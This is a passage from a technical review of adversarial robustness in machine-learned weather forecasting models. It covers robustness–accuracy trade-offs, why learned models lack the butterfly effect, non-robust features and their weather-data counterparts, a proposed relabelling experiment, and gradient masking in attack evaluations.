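| 1.2 | 0.32 | 1.64 |

Once the trade-off begins, gaining robustness means losing a lot of accuracy on clean data. At ε = 1, lowering the slope from 4 to 2 reduces the average squared error under attack from 16 to 14.4 but raises it on clean data from 0 to 4. This trade-off assumes that the attack changes the reading of x but not x itself. If x itself had changed by e, the correct answer would be 4(x + e), and the slope of 4 would make no error at any ε.

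In the random-error column, a less sensitive model can also be more accurate. When s = 1, a model with the true slope of 4 has an average squared error of 16 on noisy readings, while one with a slope of 2 has an error of 8. The best forecast from an imperfect analysis may therefore be less sensitive to its input than the real atmosphere would be.

### What noise and more inputs add

The threshold at 0.80 exists only because x determines y exactly. Suppose y also includes an unpredictable part with a standard deviation of 1. Even a model with the correct slope then makes errors that the attacker can enlarge, and lowering the slope slightly adds a much smaller penalty than before. By Javanmard and colleagues' formulas, the best slope is then below 4 for any ε above zero, and about 3.4 at ε = 0.5. Every weather forecast has some unpredictable part, so even a small attack budget should involve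 some trade-off.

An attacker's task gets easier as the number of input values grows. Javanmard and colleagues consider many independent values, each with a standard deviation of 1, and limit the total length of the alteration. Without unpredictable noise, the threshold for that length stays at 0.80 however many values there are, but the typical length of the whole input grows. With 10,000 values, the input typically has a length of 100, and an attacker can reach the threshold by changing each value by only 0.008.

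Inputs that vary little but matter a lot lower the threshold further. For two independent inputs with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 0.11. The best defence then mainly lowers the weight on the less variable input, because ignoring it reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly. In a forecast, a weak but fast-growing pattern in the analysis would play a similar role. Adversarial training against false readings would tend to suppress the model's response to that pattern, even where the response is physically correct.

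The trade-off also depends on the amount of training data. Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces ordinary error when there are fewer training examples than parameters, and increases it when examples are plentiful. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with images, most clearly with handwritten digits. Forty years of reanalysis at six-hour intervals contain about 58,000 states, which is few for a model whose input has 36 million numbers. Adversarial training might therefore help weather models, but each state contains many regions that obey the same physics, so the effective number of examples is much larger than 58,000.

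### Random noise as a cheaper defence

In Javanmard and colleagues' setting, defending against the worst case and training with random noise each shrink all the weights by a common factor, so with the right amount of noise the two methods produce the same model. The table shows this for one input at a size of 1.0, where both slopes are 2.

Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, proved a similar result for linear methods of removing noise from a signal. An inverse problem means recovering a signal from noisy or incomplete measurements, as in data assimilation. In their experiments with neural networks, adding random noise during training also improved worst-case robustness in sharpening photographs and reconstructing medical scans, though for problems other than noise removal it could be less effective than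 the best defence. The method is attractive for large models because it avoids the computationally intensive search for a worst-case perturbation.

This seems to conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on random noise barely protected a network against attack. The amount of noise may explain the difference. In the linear setting with 10,000 inputs, noise needs a standard deviation of 1 in every input, or a total length of about 100, to match an attack of total length 1. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed the noise to change each pixel by no more than the attack could. For a weather model, noise many times larger than the errors it is meant to guard against could hide much of the useful detail in the analysis.

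There is less evidence about how much accuracy is lost by making actual forecasting models robust. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, attacked a network that forecasts wind power for the whole of Germany. On their robustness scale from 0 to 1, the network scored below 0.10 with ordinary training and above 0.46 with adversarial training. The scale measures the effect of attacks, so a network with a high score could still make worse forecasts from untampered data. A defence does not always reduce accuracy noticeably. For example, Nguyen and Raff's penalty on excessive sensitivity did not noticeably raise the error on untampered house-price data.

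### Less sensitive and more accurate

Among the weather models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied, the less sensitive ones made better forecasts. Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. All four were trained on ERA5 at the same spatial resolution with the same kind of loss. The researchers ran each network continuously from 24 start dates in 2020 and 2021, with 16 slightly different starting states per date.

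A forecast counted as skilful while the pattern of its departures from the seasonal average, measured in the height of the 500 hPa surface, had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real pattern. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0. Tiny differences between starting states grew faster as the time step shortened. In the 24-hour network they grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size, while in the 1-hour network the smallest differences grew fastest, first at small scales and then at larger ones, much as in the butterfly effect.

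These results alone do not show that sensitivity caused the loss of skill, because each pass through a network adds some error. The 1-hour network needs 48 passes to reach day two, while the 24-hour network needs about nine to reach the end of its skilful period. Earlier users of Pangu-Weather took the longest steps they could and used the shorter-step networks only for the hours in between. The 1-hour network can also behave unphysically near the poles when it runs continuously, so the team excluded latitudes above 60° when measuring growth.

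For a more controlled comparison, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates some features of the atmosphere. Their version has 8 slow variables that represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones that represent small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on either the slow variables alone or all 264, with time steps 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the numerical solution's.

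The network trained only on the slow variables, with the longest step, behaved like today's learned weather models. It forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. The network with all the variables and the shortest step reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but its forecast error for the slow variables was about seven times as large. Networks trained only on the slow variables lacked the butterfly effect even at the shortest step, which makes it less likely that the error growth in the 1-hour Pangu-Weather comes only from the number of passes through the network.

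Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both results to coarse-graining, which removes the fast, small scales from the training data. Without those scales, the network lacks the route by which tiny errors grow quickly and spread, but it can still learn the average effect of those scales on large-scale weather. A physics-based model that includes the small scales explicitly also reproduces their rapid error growth.

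A network that receives all the variables could, in principle, ignore the fast ones and forecast the slow ones as well as a network that receives only the slow ones. In the experiment, however, after only one step, the networks given all the variables had errors in the slow variables six to seven times as large as those of the slow-only networks with the same time step. Their task was harder because the loss also required them to predict the fast variables. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the difficulty of training, as Yang and colleagues argue for images, and better training might recover some of it.

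The team also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physics-based models cannot do this for long, because processes such as friction and mixing, which smooth out differences as time moves forward, amplify them when time is reversed. On ERA5, a network trained to step backwards was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward network. In Lorenz 96, this ability disappeared when the training data included all the variables and the shortest step. A learned model can therefore be accurate over several days while lacking the true system's sensitivity, even backwards in time, where small differences in the true system grow explosively.

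### Random insensitivity and worst-case robustness

The Pangu-Weather results do not yet contradict the pattern in vision, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues used only random perturbations. Most were smooth patterns thousands of kilometres across, and a check with independent random noise gave similar results. Neither kind of perturbation is chosen to lie in the direction in which a model is most sensitive. Winkler and Denhard found perturbations that grew from the first step in the 24-hour network, even though the same network damped random noise. The network with the longest skilful forecasts is therefore insensitive on average, but not in every direction.

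The evidence from Lorenz 96 is somewhat stronger. The team estimated growth rates by repeatedly shrinking a perturbation back to a tiny size and letting it grow again, which gradually turns it towards the fastest-growing direction. Converted to atmospheric time, errors in the slow variables doubled in about 4 hours in the true system and about 30 hours in the slow-only network with the longest step. The network's low sensitivity in this case therefore extends beyond typical random directions. However, a designed perturbation could still grow faster for a short time, as singular vectors do, and an attacker has far fewer directions to choose from in a system with 8 variables than in a global analysis.

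Attacking all four Pangu-Weather networks with the same perturbation budget would show whether the 24-hour version is also the most robust in the worst case. The comparison would need to separate false readings from real changes, because a network that ignores a real change is excessively invariant.

### Other explanations of the missing butterfly effect

If low sensitivity comes from something other than coarse-graining, restoring sensitivity might reduce accuracy less than the Pangu-Weather results suggest. The training loss is one possible cause, because squared error rewards averaging, which could remove the small-scale differences from which rapid growth begins. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the main cause. Their Lorenz 96 networks all used squared error, but some still showed butterfly-like growth. GenCast does not blur its forecasts in this way,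 yet Selz and Craig found no butterfly effect in it.

Selz and Craig suspected that learned weather models lack the butterfly effect because they are trained on analyses. Data assimilation keeps correcting the state towards new observations, so a sequence of analyses does not follow the free evolution of any single model. To test this explanation, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model run without assimilation. These networks also lacked the butterfly effect, although PlaSim has it, so assimilation cannot be the only cause.

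Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, suggest that learned models may follow physical laws different from the equations in physics-based models. They propose that a model's internal description of the atmosphere moves towards the minimum of a learned quantity similar to energy. States heading for the same minimum would tend to move closer together, which might help explain why tiny differences grow so slowly. This is still a hypothesis. Its main support is that GraphCast and Aurora adjust large scales in their early layers and smaller scales in later ones, but this does not test how differences between two forecasts grow.

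Coarse-graining has the best experimental support, but the evidence from real weather models is weaker than that from Lorenz 96. In the 1-hour Pangu-Weather model, early error growth is often fastest away from rain, unlike in physics-based models, and the network produces too much fine-scale variation. Some of the growth may come from an instability in the network rather than from real atmospheric behaviour. If so, a model with realistic sensitivity might not lose seven days of skill.

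## Non-robust features and their counterpart in weather data

Adversarial training can make an image classifier less accurate by stopping it from using patterns that help it classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attackers exploit those same patterns. A forecaster would need to know what similar patterns in weather data represent before suppressing them, because a faint pattern in the analysis may be the first sign of a storm.

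### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function g that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0

which means that its sign tends to match the label. It is γ-robustly useful if the match survives the worst alteration within the perturbation budget:

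E[ min over allowed δ of y · g(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. The artificial data set of Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust useful features. Its one strong feature scores 0.90 on clean data and 0.84 after an attacker shifts every input by 0.06. The average of its 10,000 weak features, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, scores 0.95 on clean data and −0.95 after the same attack. Ordinary training favours the weak features because it selects only for usefulness on clean data.

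Whether a feature counts as robust depends on how we measure changes to the input. Suppose two classes differ in two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Moving an example from one class average to the other takes a change of 2 in the first number but only 0.2 in the second, so an attacker limited in the raw size of the change will alter the second. Relative to the natural spread of the data, though, the second is harder to change, because the move takes four standard deviations, compared with two for the first. Ilyas and colleagues prove for a simple problem of this kind that vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two measures.

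In weather data, a budget based on the background error matrix B uses the second way of measuring, with forecast errors instead of the spread of the data. Where the background is usually accurate, a pattern of a few tenths of a kelvin can be hard to reverse within such a budget.

### A training set with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether non-robust features alone could teach a network to recognise real pictures. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a wrong class for each training picture. They altered each picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class, then changed its label to match. The pixel values typically changed by about 2 steps on the 256-step scale. To a person, the altered pictures look like normal photographs with the wrong labels.

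Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. In one version of the experiment they chose the wrong classes at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule that labeled every bird a "cat" and every deer a "dog". They repeated both versions on a simplified form of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
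|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned from this set what birds look like would label every new bird a cat and score close to zero. Much of what the network learned must have come from the faint alterations, so they contained patterns that also occur in real cats and dogs.

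This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Leaks, bugs and copied networks

Several researchers published replies within months. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also contained weak traces of robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so part of the 63.3% probably came from such traces. With the fixed labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the fixed-label result is the stronger evidence.

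Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. Each step of the search pushed one network towards the wrong label while keeping the predictions of ten other networks correct. These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-label experiment with these examples, the new network classified 2.5% of real pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% when the standard attack was used.

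Such examples exploit quirks of one trained network. Nakkiran shows how a quirk can arise, using pictures that are almost entirely black or almost entirely white. A simple classifier can tell them apart even if every pixel changes by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But a large network trained until it had memorised some wrong labels changed its answer after a change of 0.01.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts that adversarial examples can also be bugs, but claims that fixing every bug would still leave the examples that exploit useful features.

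*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) suggests instead that the new network partly copies the old one. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, with its wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures reached 49.7% accuracy. In another experiment, Wallace used a network that reads handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes as digits. A second network trained on the clothes then read 91% of real digits correctly.

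Engstrom and colleagues reply that their theory predicts the copying of features, since copying a useless feature would not help on real pictures. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples were just as consistent with the first network's answers, yet the new network learned almost nothing about the correct labels from them.

### Later evidence on images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under more than one kind of training. They built one version of CIFAR-10 containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version to do one of four tasks: name the object, match two views of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could name objects from what each network had learned,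 as a fraction of the result with ordinary pictures. The lowest fraction across the four tasks was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained on the same task, but poorly between tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This is consistent with the original accuracy figures but weakens the claim that the features describe the objects themselves. It is also a reason to expect GraphCast and Pangu-Weather to share faults, since both learn to minimise forecast error on ERA5.

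Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often attacks exploit features and how often bugs. They counted an adversarial example as a bug if it barely affected four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. A sizeable share of the smallest successful attacks were bugs, while larger attacks mostly changed features. Bugs were also fragile. After a small random rotation, crop or change of colour, about 86% of the examples built not to transfer went back to their original label, compared with under 5% of standard ones.

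One possible source of bugs is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal numbers, so the features overlap. For example, a common ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the overlap does little harm on natural pictures because few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate combinations that natural pictures never produce.

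Non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

### Precursors and artefacts

A faint predictive pattern in weather data may be a physical precursor, such as a slight ripple in the jet stream that grows into a storm two days later. The later weather would be different without the ripple, so a correct model has to respond to it.

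The pattern may instead be an artefact of the grid, the reanalysis or the network. Suppose a reanalysis slightly overestimates the humidity over one stretch of ocean whenever a certain satellite is out of range, then corrects it when the satellite returns. A network can learn to predict this drying even though the real air never dried, and its score will improve because the same reanalysis supplies both the input and the answer.

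Image researchers would call both the precursor and the artefact non-robust. In forecasting, we can distinguish them by the true flow map Φ. If a precursor changes in the real atmosphere, the later weather changes too, and a good model's forecast should change with it. When an artefact changes the model's forecast, the weather stays the same or changes in some other way. Adversarial training that keeps the original forecast as its target would suppress the model's response to both.

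*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, asks whether the features that Ilyas and colleagues found are real aspects of the world, and calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. Weather research has an advantage here because a physics-based model can at least estimate the correct response.

| Pattern | Does it help predict ERA5? | Do other networks trained on ERA5 respond to it? | Does the atmosphere respond to it? |
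|---|---|---|---|
| Physical precursor | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Artefact of the reanalysis | Yes | Usually | No |
| Quirk of one network | No | Rarely | No, or not in the same way |

Transfer between networks, the test used by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues, can therefore identify a quirk but cannot distinguish a precursor from an artefact of the reanalysis. To make that distinction, forecasters need a physics-based model or independent observations. An earlier version of ECMWF's physics-based model helped produce ERA5, so the current version may share some of ERA5's biases and is not ideal for this purpose.

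### Sensitivities compared with physics

Jorge Baño-Medina and colleagues made such a comparison in 2025 for Xynthia, a violent storm that struck western Europe in February 2010. They calculated how sensitive a learned model's 36-hour forecast of the storm was to each part of its starting state, and compared the result with the same calculation made by running a linearized physics-based model backwards. Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, report that the two sensitivity patterns closely resembled each other and that perturbations based on them had similar effects on the cyclone.

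This is the most direct evidence that a learned model uses real precursors. An attacker who followed those gradients would largely be changing things that matter to the storm. But the evidence covers only one storm at a short lead time, and a close match in the broad pattern does not rule out small artefacts that an attack could exploit.

Whittaker and Di Luca used gradients to search for a worse version of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Their model, NeuralGCM, solves the equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network for the remaining processes. Changes to the starting state, eight days before the peak, produced a heatwave up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme of 75 ensemble members. The extra heat came with a stronger stationary high and larger waves in the jet stream, as in real heatwaves. The largest temperature change at the start was about 5 °C, which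 is not tiny but is smaller than the largest difference between an ensemble member and the average, 7.6 °C.

A model can also make accurate predictions with the wrong sensitivities. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues, 2025) studies cBottle, a network that generates a plausible atmosphere for a given date and pattern of sea surface temperatures. The network's gradients predicted changes in its own output fairly well. But when the researchers used them to calculate how warming each part of the ocean would affect the Earth's overall radiation balance, the effect in the Pacific was 10 to 100 times larger than in physics-based models. Some of the gradients also showed a tiled pattern that has no counterpart in the ocean or the air. Dobra and colleagues suspect that the Pacific discrepancy may partly reflect the network's strong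 dependence on the date, so it may not be a pure artefact. Even so, checking gradients against the network's own output is not enough to show that its sensitivities are physically correct.

The forecast an attack produces can also contain clues. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) attacked GraphCast's full-resolution (0.25-degree) forecasts of tropical cyclones. They steered the storms effectively, but the altered forecasts lacked realistic contrasts in temperature, pressure-surface height and wind, and were even blurrier than usual. The same happened with a version of GraphCast fine-tuned to keep fine detail.

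If the attack had only replaced the starting state with another realistic one, the storm should have been about as sharp as in GraphCast's other forecasts. The blurring suggests that the altered states were unlike those GraphCast was trained on. It does not show that the new track was wrong, because a cyclone drifts with the broad winds around it, and an attack could alter those winds in a physically sensible way and still damage the storm's structure.

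### What transfers from GraphCast to Pangu-Weather

The starting states that Vonich and Hakim optimised for GraphCast seem to contain both real corrections and artefacts. On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, and weather-balloon data independently suggest that part of that circulation is too weak in ERA5. But a map of how much the changes to temperature varied from date to date shows a faint web of lines that follows the mesh on which GraphCast does its calculations, which has no counterpart in the atmosphere.

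Vonich and Hakim considered whether their method was itself a kind of adversarial attack. They note that an attacker tries to increase the error, while they reduced it. This is a weak defence, because a targeted attack also reduces an error, the distance to a chosen forecast, and their method used the real weather as that forecast. Their better argument is that the changes, when averaged, form a coherent physical pattern. They also repeated the method for 12 dates with a NASA reanalysis and got similar improvements. The gains therefore do not depend on using ERA5 for both the starting state and the target, although GraphCast itself was trained on ERA5.

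The optimised states reduced GraphCast's four-day forecast error by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. We cannot treat the whole difference as artefact, because Pangu-Weather takes in one state where GraphCast takes two, and so received only half of the optimised information. Pangu-Weather also has no input for vertical wind, and the researchers had to interpolate the states to its finer grid.

Their November 2026 study shows how hard it is to tell whether forecast error comes from the starting state or the model. Vonich and Hakim left the ERA5 starting state unchanged and fitted a correction to GraphCast's parameters for each date. A correction of about 90,000 numbers, or 0.25% of the model's size, reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as changing the starting state had. They then split the correction between the starting state and the parameters in 11 proportions, and the total improvement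 stayed between 74% and 80%. A better forecast therefore doesn't prove that a change to the starting state was physically right.

As the researchers shifted the correction from an even split to almost entirely the starting state, the improvement from the starting state alone rose from 29% to 75% in GraphCast, but only from 8% to 13% in Pangu-Weather. Most of the extra changes helped only GraphCast, the model they were made for.

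To pass the researchers' test, a change to the starting state had to improve both models' forecasts. Only 17% of the proposed changes passed in the first stage. Nakkiran's method did the reverse, keeping the changes that affected one network and no others.

Not everything that failed the test is necessarily a fault in GraphCast, even though the parameter correction absorbed much of it. A real repair should help from any good starting state. When Vonich and Hakim applied the correction without the altered starting state, it improved the first day's forecast by 7% but made the fifth day's 9% worse. They suggest that the correction may be specific to the day's weather or may overfit.

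### A relabelling experiment for forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a version of the relabelling experiment for a forecasting model. The nearest extension, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), is still about image classification.

A whole global forecast would be a poor substitute for a class label, because no small alteration could turn one day's forecast into another's everywhere. A single number is more practical, such as the temperature in one region two days ahead, measured as a departure from the seasonal average. The fixed-label version would then work like this:

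1. Train a network to predict this number from ERA5 states for 1979 to 2017.
2. Reverse the real departure for each date, so that 3 °C too warm becomes 3 °C too cold.
3. Within a budget based on B, search for an alteration to the starting state that makes the network forecast the reversed value.
4. Train a second network, of a different design, on the altered states and reversed values.
5. Test the second network on unaltered states from later years.

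At six-hour intervals, this gives about 57,000 training examples, slightly more than the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, though consecutive weather states are far more alike than two photographs. If the second network learns mainly from broad, obvious weather patterns, it will forecast cold when warmth is coming, and its forecasts will correlate negatively with the real temperatures. A positive correlation would mean the faint alterations contained patterns that predict real weather, or at least predict ERA5.

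Every new label in the image experiment is certain to be wrong, but the reversed value in the weather version might be right, because a small change to the atmosphere can change the weather. Checking this requires running a physics-based model from both the original and the altered state and measuring how far its forecast moves towards the reversed value. The alterations would have to be physically balanced, or they might disappear within the first hours of the physics-based forecast.

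| Second network on unaltered states | Physics-based model from the altered states | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive correlation | Moves towards the reversed value | The attack changed physical precursors, and a correct model should respond to them |
| Positive correlation | Hardly moves | The attack changed artefacts that help predict the reanalysis |
| Zero or negative correlation | Hardly moves | The attack exploited quirks of the first network |
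| Zero or negative correlation | Moves towards the reversed value | The precursors are real but differ too much from day to day for the second network to learn them |

The last outcome has no obvious equivalent in vision, where a cat has similar features in every picture. It is a serious possibility for weather because the fastest-growing perturbations (the singular vectors) change with the flow. The changes that Vonich and Hakim made to temperature and wind also lost most of their resemblance to earlier changes within a day or two.

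The replies to Ilyas and colleagues suggest three controls. The first, based on Goh's reply, is to try a simple model limited to broad patterns on the altered states. It should fail, and if it succeeds, the alterations have leaked obvious information. The second, based on Wallace's reply, is to train another network on unaltered states paired with the first network's worst forecasts. If it does as well as the network trained on altered states, the alterations were unnecessary. The third, based on Nakkiran's reply, is to make alterations that affect the first network but not several others trained separately. A network trained on states with these alterations should learn nothing useful from them.

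Nakkiran's control is especially important for forecasts because a predicted temperature carries more information about the network that produced it than one of ten labels does. In the extreme case of a linear model, enough pairs of inputs and outputs determine all the weights exactly, whether or not the model's features mean anything. If the second network forecasts well even in this control, it has probably just copied the first.

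Repeating the experiments on output from a physics-based climate model would help identify the source of the artefacts. The climate model defines the true flow map for its own output, so researchers can restart it from any altered state and compute the correct forecast. Its output also involves no data assimilation. If artefacts appear with ERA5 but not with the simulation, the reanalysis is the likely source. If they appear with both, the grid or the network is more likely.

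A single attack will probably change precursors and artefacts together, so an average over all dates could hide both. It would be better to group the altered states by how far the physics-based model's forecast moved, and train a separate second network on each group. If the network trained on the group where that forecast barely moved could still forecast ERA5, the alterations in that group would show which artefacts to look for in the data.

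## Gradient masking and other reasons an attack can fail

When an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have searched poorly for harmful alterations. Image researchers have often mistaken a poor search for a robust model. The most common cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients steer the attack away from harmful alterations that still exist within the perturbation budget. Researchers can make the same mistake with learned weather models, even undefended ones, because randomness, chaos and rounding all make the gradients hard to use.

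### How image defences spoil gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking and a way to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because an operation in the model has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of these digits, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Combined with adversarial training, this defence appeared to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

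A model that draws random numbers each time it runs has random gradients. One defence randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one draw could be wrong for the next. The defence's designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which reduced its accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws during the search and reduced the accuracy to zero. Against another randomised defence, averaging over ten draws per search step was enough for the attack to work.

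When a defense runs a long chain of computation, in which each output becomes the next input, the gradient through all the steps can vanish (shrink to almost nothing) or explode (grow out of control). PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative network to rebuild a picture as a more typical one before it reaches the classifier. Its reported accuracy under attack was 46%, but accuracy fell to 9% when Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the rebuilding left the picture unchanged, which is nearly true. In other cases an attacker can avoid differentiating through the repeated process by searching only among inputs that the process would not alter.

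Gradient masking can also arise by accident. If a developer adversarially trains a network against a weak one-step attack, the network's gradients near each image may come to point in directions that don't help the attacker. The network then resists that attack but not a better one.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
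- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the alteration still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger perturbation budget does not lead to more successes.

In each case an attacker with more freedom or information has done no better than one with less, or has failed at something that should be easy. A white-box attacker, for example, should do at least as well as a black-box attacker, because it can ignore the gradients and run the same attack.

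*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds further tests. Doubling the number of search steps should not raise the attack's success rate, and the search should start from several random points. A new attack should also work on models already known to be weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could still pass every test on their list. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree, and that researchers need a way to measure it rather than a checklist.

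### Randomness and cost in GenCast

GenCast has random gradients and a long chain of computation, though neither was designed as a defence. It refines random noise in 40 stages at each forecast step, so a two-day forecast takes 160 passes through the network. Computing an exact gradient normally requires keeping intermediate results from every pass in memory. Vonich and Hakim computed exact gradients for a 32-day GraphCast forecast, which takes 128 passes, and reached the limit of a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

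Imgrund and colleagues reduced the 160 passes to eight by using two stages per forecast step. They also drew new noise at each of the 50 steps of their search. Because momentum carries part of each gradient into later steps, the search averaged over many draws, much as Athalye and colleagues' remedy does. Imgrund and colleagues then measured the attack's effect on the full model.

Testing GenCast with only the two older attacks would have overstated its robustness, because they did not reach thresholds for extreme wind and rain that the new attack reached. The gap between the attacks was wider at larger perturbation budgets, so the older ones would have been most misleading there.

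The newer results may still understate the weakness. Imgrund and colleagues used their eight-pass approximation for both the forecast and the gradient during the search. When Athalye and colleagues approximated both the forward computation and the gradient in attacks on two image defences, one attack became many times less effective and the other stopped working. Nobody has shown whether approximating both also weakens attacks on GenCast.

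### Gradient growth in a long rollout

GraphCast uses no random noise, but a long rollout causes exploding gradients for another reason. The gradient of a forecast with respect to its starting state contains the product of the Jacobians from every step. As *Position* (2026) notes, the definition of the leading Lyapunov exponent λ contains the same product. In a chaotic system, therefore, the gradient grows with the length of the forecast T at roughly the same rate as a small error:

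size of gradient at the start ≈ exp(λT) × size of gradient at the end

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that this growth in errors can make an exact gradient useless for a search. Suppose again that errors double every two days and that temperatures on two unrelated days in the same season typically differ by 8 K.

| Lead time | Growth of the gradient | Predicted effect of a 0.1 K change | Starting change at which the prediction reaches 8 K |
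|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 times | 0.2 K | 4 K |
| 10 days | 32 times | 3.2 K | 0.25 K |
| 20 days | 1,024 times | 102 K | 0.008 K |

The predicted difference of 102 K is far too large, because the real difference would level off at around 8 K once the two forecasts had become unrelated. According to *Per Astronomix ad Astra* (2026), a paper on simulating fluids in space, the effects that keep the state within bounds do not apply to the gradient, which can keep growing. The gradient remains correct for infinitely small changes, but at 20 days it is not a useful guide to the effect of a starting change much above 0.008 K. A search that moves by 0.1 K at a time therefore takes steps more than ten times too large.

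The doubling time for a particular model is uncertain. Vonich and Hakim report about one day for GraphCast, but they describe the plotted quantity both as a root-mean-square error and as a squared difference. If it is a squared difference, the difference doubles in about two days, as in the table. If it is a root-mean-square error, the gradient grows 1,024-fold in only ten days. Either rate is only a long-run average.

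Metz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a function of one variable:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

This is a broad bowl with small ripples, which get narrower as w increases. With w = 100, the ripples' slope reaches 3.2 in either direction, while the bowl's slope at x = 5 is only 0.1. Although the ripples rise and fall by only 0.1, they make the local downhill direction point away from the bottom of the bowl almost half the time. Averaging the function over nearby points removes the ripples and leaves the bowl. Estimating the bowl's slope to within 0.05 would take about 2,000 gradients from random nearby points, but only a few dozen comparisons of the function's values at pairs of points. A search that ignores the gradient can therefore be more efficient than one that uses it.

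In a chaotic model that also uses random numbers, averaging soon takes too much computation. Averaging N samples reduces the scatter by a factor of √N. If the scatter grows in proportion to the gradient, keeping the same precision takes 4 times as many samples at two days, about 1,000 times at ten days and about a million times at 20 days.

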